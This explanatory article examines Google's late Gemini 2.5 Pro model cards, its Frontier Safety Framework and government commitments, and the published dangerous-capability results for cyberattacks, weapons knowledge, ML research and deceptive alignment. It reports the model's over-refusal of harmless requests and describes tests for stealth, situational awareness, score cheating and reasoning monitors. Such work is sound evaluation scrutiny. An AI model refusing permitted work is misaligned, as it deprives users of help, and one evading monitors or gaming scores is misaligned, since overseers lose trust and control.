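# Google's late and expanded model cards for Gemini 2.5 and its documentation of later Gemini releases

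## What is a model card, and what had Google promised to publish?

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of them when the company released it on 25 March 2025. Google launched it without a model card, the public document in which a developer describes how it built a model, what the model can do, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests. Google published a short card on 16 April and added results from its tests for severe risks on 28 April. By then critics had accused the company of breaking promises to several governments. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote of an "apparent violation" of those promises in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*.

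### Model cards and technical reports

The model card began largely inside Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses. Its main concern was bias. Commercial face-recognition systems worked badly on darker-skinned women, and nobody had noticed until the systems were in use and people complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that such software could not detect her own face. The paper therefore recommended that developers break down test results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, because a single average can hide such failures.

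"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine parts: basic model details, intended use, factors that may change the model's performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It includes completed cards for two small models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. The card was meant to be released with the model, since some readers would be deciding whether to use the model. The paper also says that the section on model details should not be a "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques", and that a developer might be unable to describe its training data.

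Unlike a smile detector, a large language model can do thousands of jobs, many of which its developer never planned. By 2023 governments were worrying less about unequal error rates than about models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developers kept the name "model card" but changed much of what went into the document. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, observed in the week of the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch that such cards generally contain detailed accounts of safety tests and their results, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published them. Some developers prefer the term "system card"; Nolan and Kahn treat the two names as interchangeable. According to Transformer, people care so much about these documents because, where companies regulate themselves, outsiders have no other way to learn whether anyone ran the tests.

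A technical report is Google's longer paper on a whole family of models, published separately from the model cards, which covers how the company built and trained the models and how they perform. Google (2025) described the two kinds of document on 22 April 2025, in a questionnaire on AI companies' practices run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It said that model cards give "essential information on models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance", while additional reports explain how its most advanced models were developed and how they work. But when asked where the public could find the results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), Google pointed to "technical reports and model cards" without saying which results belong in which. A reader who doesn't find a result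 in the card may therefore have to wait for the report, and Google gave no dates for either, promising only to publish them "regularly".

### Experimental, preview, general availability

Google releases its models under three labels: "experimental" for early trial versions, "preview" for later versions that are still unfinished, and "general availability" for finished products. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 as an experimental model.

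An experimental release can be a public one, because the label does not determine the size of the audience. Google did tell the OECD that it tests a model internally, then gives it to trusted testers outside the company, then opens it to a small portion of its users, and that it had released the image and audio abilities of Gemini 2.0 in this way. But of the three terms, Google's safety rules of the time define only general availability, which covers public deployments meant for "production use", with no significant limits on who may use the model or for what. A model can fall short of that because Google does not yet recommend building a business on it, or because Google caps how much each person may use it, even if anyone with an account can use it in a browser.

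Google's obligations depend on this distinction in product names. Its rules require a review of a dangerous model before general availability, as described below. Its promises to governments instead use the terms "public releases" in one text and "deploying" in another.

### The Frontier Safety Framework in early 2025

Those rules are the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which sets out how Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, will look for models that could contribute to severe harm and what it will do if it finds one. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework on 17 May 2024. It planned to define the dangerous capabilities, test for them periodically, and apply safeguards when a model got close to having them. It aimed to have the framework "fully implemented by early 2025". Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025 and was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. Google DeepMind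 has since issued two more versions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) centres on critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. To set a CCL, Google says it identifies the main routes by which a model could cause such harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Google calls these levels conservative and admits that it does not know how far they would translate into real-world harm.

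Version 2.0 has seven CCLs in four domains. Three of the domains concern misuse by people:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), with one CCL: the model gives a poorly resourced actor enough help with scientific protocols to raise substantially that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks, with two CCLs. One covers a model that drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, for instance by automating them; the other covers a model that makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper.
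- Machine-learning research, also with two: a model that speeds up AI progress substantially, say to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, and a model that can run the whole research process by itself at a competitive cost.

The fourth domain is deceptive alignment, by which Google means AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. Its two CCLs concern a model's ability to understand its own situation and act stealthily. At the lower level, Google proposed having an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. It had no solution for the higher level, where such monitoring is no longer enough, and listed the problem as future work.

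Google does not test its models continuously, so it sets an alert threshold below the CCL. A test score that crosses this threshold means the model might reach the CCL before Google next runs its tests. Such a model is close to the CCL but has not been shown to be dangerous.

One CCL is for making high-impact cyberattacks ten times cheaper. To test for it, Google gives the model cybersecurity tasks along with extra tools and prompting, so that the score reflects what attackers could get out of it with some effort. If the score passes the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and how much risk that brings, consulting outside experts if needed. It then draws up a response plan, which a governance body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council must approve. If the model has reached the CCL, Google recommends protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a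 trained model) at the second security level of a scale by RAND, an American research institute. Google also develops safeguards against misuse and writes a safety case, an argument that these safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The model may go to general availability only when a corporate body finds the safety case adequate. If the available safeguards are inadequate, the plan may put deployment or further development on hold.

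Almost all of this fairly detailed procedure takes place inside the company, though Google "may" bring in external evaluators. It intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that could show an exceptional jump in ability, but it does not tie the tests to launch dates. It aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and it may consider telling other organisations. Version 2.0 contains no commitment to publish test results. Google made that commitment in other documents it had signed.

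### Three sets of promises

Google had made voluntary public commitments on AI safety on three occasions before the launch. People disagree about whether the late card broke them because they interpret the wording differently.

Google's oldest promises date from July 2023, when it was among the companies that agreed to commitments drawn up with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. In the sixth, the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's "fitness for deployment". In the first commitment, the companies promised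 to develop a regime of internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, drawing on independent experts.

"Within scope" limits this considerably. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2 given as examples of that frontier. Companies did not commit to publishing reports on less powerful models. The commitments were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

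In October 2023, the G7 group of large democracies published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Google agreed to follow. The code lists eleven actions. Its language is softer than the White House text, mostly using "should" instead of "commit", but it covers more systems, because a system can count as advanced without surpassing every rival. Action 1 calls for testing at several points in a system's life, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Action 3 calls for developers to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and to keep them up to date. The OECD questionnaire, which is used to monitor adherence to the code, included a question about how new significant releases are reflected in a company's reports. Google answered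 by describing its Responsible AI Progress Report, which comes out once a year and covers many products together.

The third set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the UK government published in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, four days after Google's first FSF. Sixteen companies signed them, according to Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a general pledge to follow current best practices, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The numbered paragraphs that follow are more specific.

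Under Paragraph I, on testing, the signatories will assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, "including before deploying that model or system", and should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Frontier models here are highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the definition includes a model that only equals the best, which the White House list did not cover.

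Paragraph VII commits companies to "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. A company should still share what it withholds on those grounds with trusted actors, including its home government, which for Google is the US government.

Paragraph VIII commits the companies to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as academics, governments, civil society groups and the general public take part in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether each company's safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. The words "if at all" mean that a company may answer that nobody outside took part, so the paragraph does not commit it to outside testing.

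The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google met that deadline, having published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported version 2.0 a week before the summit.

All three texts put testing before release, or at least presuppose it. None of them gives a deadline for publishing the results.

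### What Google had published before

For Gemini 1.5, its model generation from early 2024, Google had published a technical report of more than fifty pages, with sections on its safety policies, its filtering of training data and its use of outside testers. When the OECD asked for examples of its documentation a year later, Google still cited this report. Google replied that external groups, including subject experts and "a government body", had designed their own methods for testing Gemini 1.5. Some worked on it full-time and others for one or two days a week. Some tested the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and reported numerical results. Google did not name the government body in its reply, but Nolan and Kahn report that it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AI Safety Institute, the state body that evaluates advanced models and that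 became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An account like this that also named the testers would be roughly what paragraph VIII asks for.

Gemini 2.0 was the first new generation after Seoul, and Google had no such report for it. In the same answers, Google cites Gemini 2.0 as an example of careful, phased release, but not of documentation. Outsiders had no report like the one on Gemini 1.5 to tell them who had tested the new models, how, and with what results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, the latest technical report on a Gemini generation was still the one on Gemini 1.5.

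## What did Google publish in the first weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tuesday 25 March 2025 with a blog post that was mostly about test scores and did not contain the word "safety". In the post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, claimed that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". The model had entered LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, in first place. It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by hundreds of experts, which Google called the best result for any model working without tools. It scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The next day, Google added results from one more test, on handling very long inputs.

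On launch day, subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month in the US, could choose the model in the Gemini app. Developers could use it through AI Studio, Google's website for building with its models, or through a free programming interface that allowed 25 requests a day. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free access for anyone to 25 March. That is right for developer access, but in the app the model was limited to subscribers until the weekend. Google described the new version in its release notes for developers as "a public experimental Gemini model".

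Within the week, the newsletter Transformer called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and the newsletter asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it was better than those models, carried the same risk. A lead on mathematics and coding tests doesn't show that a model is more dangerous in biology, but it is a good reason to ask, and Google had published nothing that would answer the question. Google DeepMind had not replied to the newsletter by publication.

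On Saturday 29 March Google opened the model to all Gemini app users, paying or not. Li's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users* called this a "rather unexpected move" because Google had announced the model only four days earlier. Google said on X that "the team is sprinting" and wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", as quoted in Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. Free users got tighter limits on how often they could use it, according to Engadget's *Google's new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*, and subscribers kept a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). TIME later put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

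### The "experimental" explanation

Google gave the press two accounts of the missing model card in two days. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart.

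On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the technology news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation. According to TIME, she said that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google had already run its safety tests. Such releases, she said, were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before general availability, when Google would publish a card describing the tests.

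A developer that expects to change a model in response to feedback may reasonably prefer to document the version that people will end up using, since a card for a trial version could soon be out of date. But this argument works only if the trial is small, and by 3 April Google had already given the model to all users of its app, limiting only how much each person could use it. Doshi's account also removes the most obvious excuse for a delay, because if the tests were complete, Google had only to write up the results.

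On 4 April Google moved the model from its experimental release into public preview, with prices and higher limits, and announced the change in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Paying developers could now send up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily maximum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). The limit on the free interface had been five a minute. Kavukcuoglu had written in the launch post that pricing would let people use the model "for scaled production use", which is hard to reconcile with a limited trial. The preview was the same model under a new name, and its identifier still ended in 03-25, the launch date. The free experimental version stayed available.

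From 4 April Google was selling a model that it no longer called experimental but that still had no card. Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April, a week after the "forthcoming" statement. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety after bringing it to market. She blamed competition, which she thought was lowering standards across the industry. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, concluded that companies unable to keep their voluntary promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly", and that lawmakers should require transparency.

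OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool in February without a system card. It published one 22 days later, according to TIME, the same delay as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The card of 16 April

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, during the preview and before the production launch to which Doshi had tied it. *Fortune* counted six pages and TIME eight. The file has eight, made up of an unnumbered cover and seven numbered pages. *Fortune* may have left out the cover and the last page, which holds little more than the end of a list.

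The model card opens with Google's plans for further documentation. Google says it will publish a detailed technical report once for each model family, with the next one coming after the 2.5 series reaches general availability. It will also publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Of these three kinds of document, only the card was available on 16 April. The rest of the card has six sections.

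**Model Information** describes the model as the next step in the Gemini 2.0 series, despite its name. It accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, and produces up to 64,000 tokens of text. Its architecture is a sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for any given input. Google credits design "refinements" for better training but does not describe them or give the model's size.

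The Model Data section covers training in two short paragraphs. Google first trained the model on public web documents, code, images, audio and video, then on example instructions with responses, human preferences and records of tool use. It removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. The section doesn't name any datasets or give quantities.

**Implementation and Sustainability** is about Google's own chips and software. Google says the chips' efficiency is in line with its commitment to operate sustainably, but gives no figure for energy use.

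**Evaluation** is the most detailed section. One page explains how Google made its comparisons, and the next is a table comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on twelve benchmarks. Google included results where rivals did better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified against Gemini's 63.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% against 52.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. Google also disclosed that it took its rivals' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified it let Gemini make several attempts and judge them itself, and it used Gemini to grade one of the image tests.

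All the Gemini scores in the table are for the experimental version of 25 March, and Google dates the results "as of March 2025". Google could therefore have published this half of the card more than two weeks earlier.

Under **Intended Usage and Limitations**, Google recommends the model for reasoning, coding, long inputs and work that mixes text with images or sound. It also lists weaknesses it attributes to large models in general, such as inventing facts and struggling with complex logic. It lists no uses to avoid, although it had pledged at the Seoul summit to report them.

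**Ethics and Safety** takes up about the last two and a half pages. Google lists the kinds of test it used: automated and human evaluations during training, red-teaming by specialist teams, automated red-teaming, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the team that built the model. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance data and made the release decision.

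Google gives numbers for only some of the automated tests and reports nothing from the human red-teaming. It describes the results of the assurance evaluations, which sound like the most independent of the tests, only as "low violation rates" and an "improvement in safety profile" over Gemini 1.5. The main safety limitations Google admits to are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and that its refusals can sound "preachy", both faults of excessive caution. Google gives no examples or count of the harmful things users could persuade the model to do.

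### Why the safety numbers say so little

Google's capabilities table gives actual scores for Gemini and its rivals, but its safety table gives only the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, which Google had released the previous September. The safety table leaves out Gemini 2.0, the generation in between.

Google calls these differences "absolute" percentages, meaning percentage points. Violations of its safety policies fell by 3.6 points on text prompts, 4.2 points on prompts with images and 2.1 points across several languages. The tone of refusals improved by 5.7 points, and the ability to follow instructions while staying safe improved by 12.6 points.

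A fall of 3.6 points is compatible with very different models. Suppose Google used 1,000 test prompts. If the old model broke the rules on 40 of them, the new one breaks them on 4, or one in 250. If the old model broke them on 300, the new one breaks them on 264, more than one in four. Google would print −3.6% in both cases. A reader can work out only that the old model failed at least 3.6% of the time, because the new model's failure rate can't be below zero.

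Even an accurate failure rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompts were, because a good model may fail more often on prompts designed to trick it than a poor model does on ordinary questions. Google does not publish the prompts or say how many it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change of two points is more than chance. The tests cover everyday content rules on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice. They do not measure whether a model can help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

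Google soon showed that these scores were fragile. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a later version of the card dated 9 May, scored the same March model against the same Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 again, using revised tests.

| Automated test | Change in the 16 April card | Change in the 9 May card |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Safety violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
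| Safety violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Neither model had changed, but Google had adjusted the automatic grader to make fewer mistakes and had updated the sets of prompts. The reported improvement on text nearly doubled, the improvement on images shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size, and two-thirds of the gain in following instructions disappeared. Improving the tests was reasonable, and Google warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Still, the 4.2-point gain on images that readers saw in April was replaced in less than a month. If Google had published each model's rates, and not just the differences between them, readers could have seen which model's results had changed under the new tests.

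### Did the card mention the Frontier Safety Framework?

Press coverage of the card gave the impression that Google had left the FSF out altogether. Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reported on 18 April that Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had noted that the document "doesn't mention" the FSF. Wildeford made his comments to TechCrunch, according to the IAPS notice *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*. Gülen also called the document a technical report, although Google had said in it that the technical report was still to come.

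A copy of the card stored on 19 April mentions the framework once, in a list of test types under "Ethics and Safety". The bullet reads "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations according to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF)". Taken literally, the claim was therefore wrong on that date.

The claim could still have been right on the 16th or 17th if Google added the line afterwards, and only an earlier copy could rule that out. There is no sign of such an edit, though. The stored copy has its original date and no revision note, whereas Google marked the 9 May version as updated on the cover and inside. Gülen's article has no correction either. Most likely, the critics or the reporters who summarised them overlooked one bullet in a list of six, or turned a complaint about missing results into one about a missing name.

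The complaint about results was justified. In the bullet, Google stated that it had carried out FSF evaluations, but it gave no score or critical capability level and did not report whether the model had crossed an alert threshold. Google added all of that to the card on 28 April.

### The experts' objections and Google's reply

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported the reaction on 17 April, the day after the card appeared. In a long thread on X, Bankston called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He wanted to see, for instance, the results of attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He thought Google might have left them out because it had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model, and perhaps still had not. Or it might have finished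 them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all Google users.

The evidence from those weeks isn't enough to decide between the two. Doshi had said that the tests were done, and a policy of waiting would fit both her explanation and the timetable at the front of the card. But if the policy was to wait for wide access, Google met that condition on 29 March. The policy makes sense only if it depended on the release label, regardless of how many people had access.

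Google may not have finished its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) evaluations before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April its spokesperson said that development evaluations and assurance evaluations were complete before release, but did not mention the FSF evaluations, which Google lists as a separate kind of test in the model card. The card originally included the FSF evaluations in a list of those conducted "prior to release". By 9 May Google had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the FSF tests out of the list into a sentence of their own, though this may have been only an editorial change. Nothing that Google published in April up to that point gives a date for the FSF tests, which mattered most to its critics.

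Wildeford said Google had published so little information, weeks after releasing the model, that it was impossible to verify whether the company was living up to its public safety commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. He also questioned whether Google was committed to publishing such results on time.

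A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had broken its commitments, and said a more detailed technical report would follow when Google released the final version of the model family. The spokesperson did not explain how Google interpreted those commitments. Google also said that it tests its models and tries to break them before release, even when its reports leave out the details.

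Google's promise of a fuller report "once per model family" worried Bankston. Developers often train a finished model further for a particular job, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave quite differently from the original. With one report per family, Google might publish no separate test results for these versions.

Meta's card for Llama 4, released that month, was about as short as Google's and drew similar complaints. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for its new GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". But OpenAI released its stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, the day Google published its card, and had published a safety report for them by the following day.

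By 17 April, Google had said it would make Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students. It had also announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no report either. A spokesperson told reporters that a report on Flash was "coming soon". Woodside hoped this meant Google would publish more often, including test results for models it had not yet released to the public.

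## What did the expanded card of 28 April 2025 add?

In its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google mentioned its tests for severe risks but gave no results. The expanded card gave results for all four domains of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) and a verdict on each of the seven critical capability levels (CCLs). According to Google, the model had reached none of them. It had crossed the alert threshold for one, Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Google disclosed this almost five weeks after people began using the model.

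No public copy of the 28 April file seems to survive. The closest is the card dated 9 May, three days after Google released a newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 05-06 model. Google put most of the new material under notes headed "Update", so a reader can work out most of what the April text said about the original 03-25 model. Google explains in the notes that it recalculated the score for machine-learning research and replaced the deceptive-alignment results with results from improved tests, but it does not give the old numbers for either. The names are also confusing, because Google says in a footnote that it no longer calls the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" but still uses that name for it in much of the frontier safety section.

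| Domain | Test | Result for the 03-25 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Older hacking challenges | 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium, 1 of 13 hard |
| Cyberattacks | New benchmark of attack skills | 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard |
| Machine-learning research | RE-Bench | Average normalised score of 0.73 |
| Deceptive alignment | Stealth; situational awareness | 2 of 5 challenges; 2 of 11 challenges |
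| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Experts' assessment of the model's answers | A written judgement, no score |

### The cyberattack alert

Google measures hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced security professional.

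Google uses the older suite only to judge Cyber Autonomy Level 1, the CCL for a model that drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. It reasons that a model that does badly on these challenges cannot run a whole attack by itself. But the model could still save a human attacker a lot of work on parts of an attack that the suite doesn't test, so a low score is not evidence about whether it has reached Cyber Uplift Level 1.

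Google built a new benchmark for that CCL. It used intelligence about real attacks and advice from experts to choose a representative set of cyberattacks. It then identified the skills these attacks require: finding information about a target, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It matched challenges from an outside supplier to these skills. Google reasoned that a model that automates even part of this work could make a sophisticated attack cheaper. Google states in the card that there are 50 challenges, but the results add up to 48, the number it later gave elsewhere.

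The 03-25 version solved 21 of the 48 challenges, including a third of the hard ones. Google says this was enough to pass the alert threshold, and that revisions "in the next few months" could lead to a model that reaches the CCL. It concluded that this model had not reached it, mainly because the model still struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google considers representative of real attacks.

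Google did not publish the threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, concluded in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges had apparently triggered the alert. He thought the tests seemed good but objected to the elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Google had barely described its elicitation, and he expected the model would already do much better with better tools and software around it. He also noted that Google had not explained how it would decide that a model had reached the CCL, or how the results compared with what people can do.

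Google answered part of this in mid-2025, in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family. The model could run commands and Python scripts. It had between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge, consistent with the ten or more that Stein-Perlman had heard about, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. But Google described the software around the model as "a simple harness", so his main worry remains.

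According to the technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge on the new benchmark, while the other Gemini models had 10 to 30. Extra attempts raise a score even if the model is no better. A model that solves a challenge in 3% of attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 70% chance in 40. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over earlier models may have come from the extra attempts.

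In that report Google also raised the number of hard challenges solved from 4 to 6 of 12, for versions up to June. It still judged that the model had not reached the CCL, but it wrote that the model struggled with "many" of the hard challenges, instead of "most" as in the card. Google did not publish the threshold, so readers could not check whether solving half of these professional-level challenges was still below it.

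### Biology, chemistry and nuclear risks

Google tested for weapons risks in two ways. It scored the model on multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks, and it had experts assess the model's answers to open-ended questions about single steps toward an attack.

The multiple-choice part has six sets of questions on subjects such as virology, laboratory protocols and gene cloning. Google ran each set 100 times with the answers shuffled, so that a model could not gain from favouring one position, such as the first. Google treats a low score as evidence that a model is less likely to be able to cause severe harm, because an attacker would need this kind of knowledge. A high score doesn't provide that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, since knowledge alone isn't enough to build a weapon. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on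 all six sets.

Google compared these scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the results in the card's June edition with the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six sets and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect, because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct answer while the model had to pick only one. Still, by this measure, the multiple-choice tests could no longer do much to rule out dangerous capabilities.

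The verdict therefore rested on the open-ended questions. These ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones only someone with a PhD and years of experience could answer, and they covered different kinds of attacker, equipment and intended harm. The experts found the answers often more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and in some areas "potentially actionable", but judged that the model did not "consistently or completely" help a user past the key bottlenecks. Google didn't say what the bottlenecks were, how often the model got someone past one, how often would be too often, or how many experts took part. It had good reason to keep the bottlenecks secret, since a list of them would be useful to an attacker, but the other details carry much less risk.

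Google states in the card that it asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons. It adds that its external testers include chemistry in their work, but it reports none of their results. The published evidence on chemistry comes from one set of multiple-choice questions, which is thin for a domain that includes chemical weapons.

Google also argued that many of the answers were already available from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. It repeated the argument in the technical report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw this as a troubling sign and wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* (2025) that it "risks frog boiling". If Google judges each model against the one before, several small steps can add up to a large one without any of them looking alarming. Google also compares the model with what a person could find by searching openly available sources.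 It describes the model's advantage over that as "incremental" but gives no measurement of it.

### How 0.73 can stand beside "10-30%"

Google tested machine-learning research skills with RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the model must speed up a training script without changing the result. Google left out two of the problems because they need internet access, which it doesn't allow during tests.

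The card gives two very different results for this benchmark. The summary table lists an average normalised score of 0.73, but in the text Google writes that the model achieves "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance".

The 0.73 is a position on a scale where 0 is the result of a poor but working starting solution, supplied with each problem, and 1 is the result of a good solution by the problem's author. If *y* is the model's raw result, *s* the starting solution's and *r* the author's, the normalised score is (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*). For example, if the starting solution earns 20 points and the author's earns 120, a model that earns 93 points scores (93 − 20) / 100, or 0.73. Human experts can score above 1, so the model reaches somewhat less than 73% of their performance, though the share is unlikely to be as low as 30%.

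Most of the gap probably comes from which runs were counted. METR, the research non-profit that created RE-Bench, assumes that a model can split 32 hours into many short attempts and submit the best one. Google followed this method and explained it in the technical report. In one setting, it ran the model 64 times for 45 minutes each, drew random samples of 43 runs (about 32 hours of work), and kept the highest score in each sample. On one problem it used the average instead, because the model can't see its own score there and so couldn't know which attempt to submit.

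Taking the best of many runs makes a great difference if a model's scores vary widely between runs. For example, a model that scored 0.2 on nine runs out of ten and 0.75 on the tenth would average about 0.26, but its best score in 43 runs would almost always be 0.75. Google could honestly report either figure, depending on whether it was describing a typical attempt or the best of many.

Both numbers may also appear in the same document because Google didn't update all of the text. Google says in its notes that it corrected the RE-Bench chart and the table entry, which it "recalculated using METR's methodology". It doesn't mention the sentence with "10-30%", which is most likely left over from the April text, when Google was scoring the runs differently. The deceptive-alignment pages have a similar leftover, where Google says it plans to publish details of its tests in an upcoming paper,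 even though it notes shortly afterwards that the paper is out. In the technical report, Google replaced the 10–30% figure with a statement that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions.

The old figure mattered because Google seems to have based an argument on it. Google had no dedicated test for Machine Learning R&D Uplift Level 1, the CCL for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In the card, it judged that the model had "likely" not reached this level, because the model's median performance on RE-Bench was poor compared with experts. In the technical report, Google instead reasoned that the model was still below the alert threshold, which it had set higher than human performance. It expected RE-Bench's short, self-contained tasks to be especially easy for AI systems, so matching people on them would prove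 little. That is a sensible view, but it means that a model could match human experts on Google's only test for this domain without triggering an alert, which readers of the card could not have known.

Scores that depend on the best run are also vulnerable to cheating, because one run that exploits a scoring flaw can set the result. Google examined how the best RE-Bench run earned its score to check that the approach was plausible. It also used AI assistance to look for obvious cheating across its tests and found none.

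### Deceptive alignment

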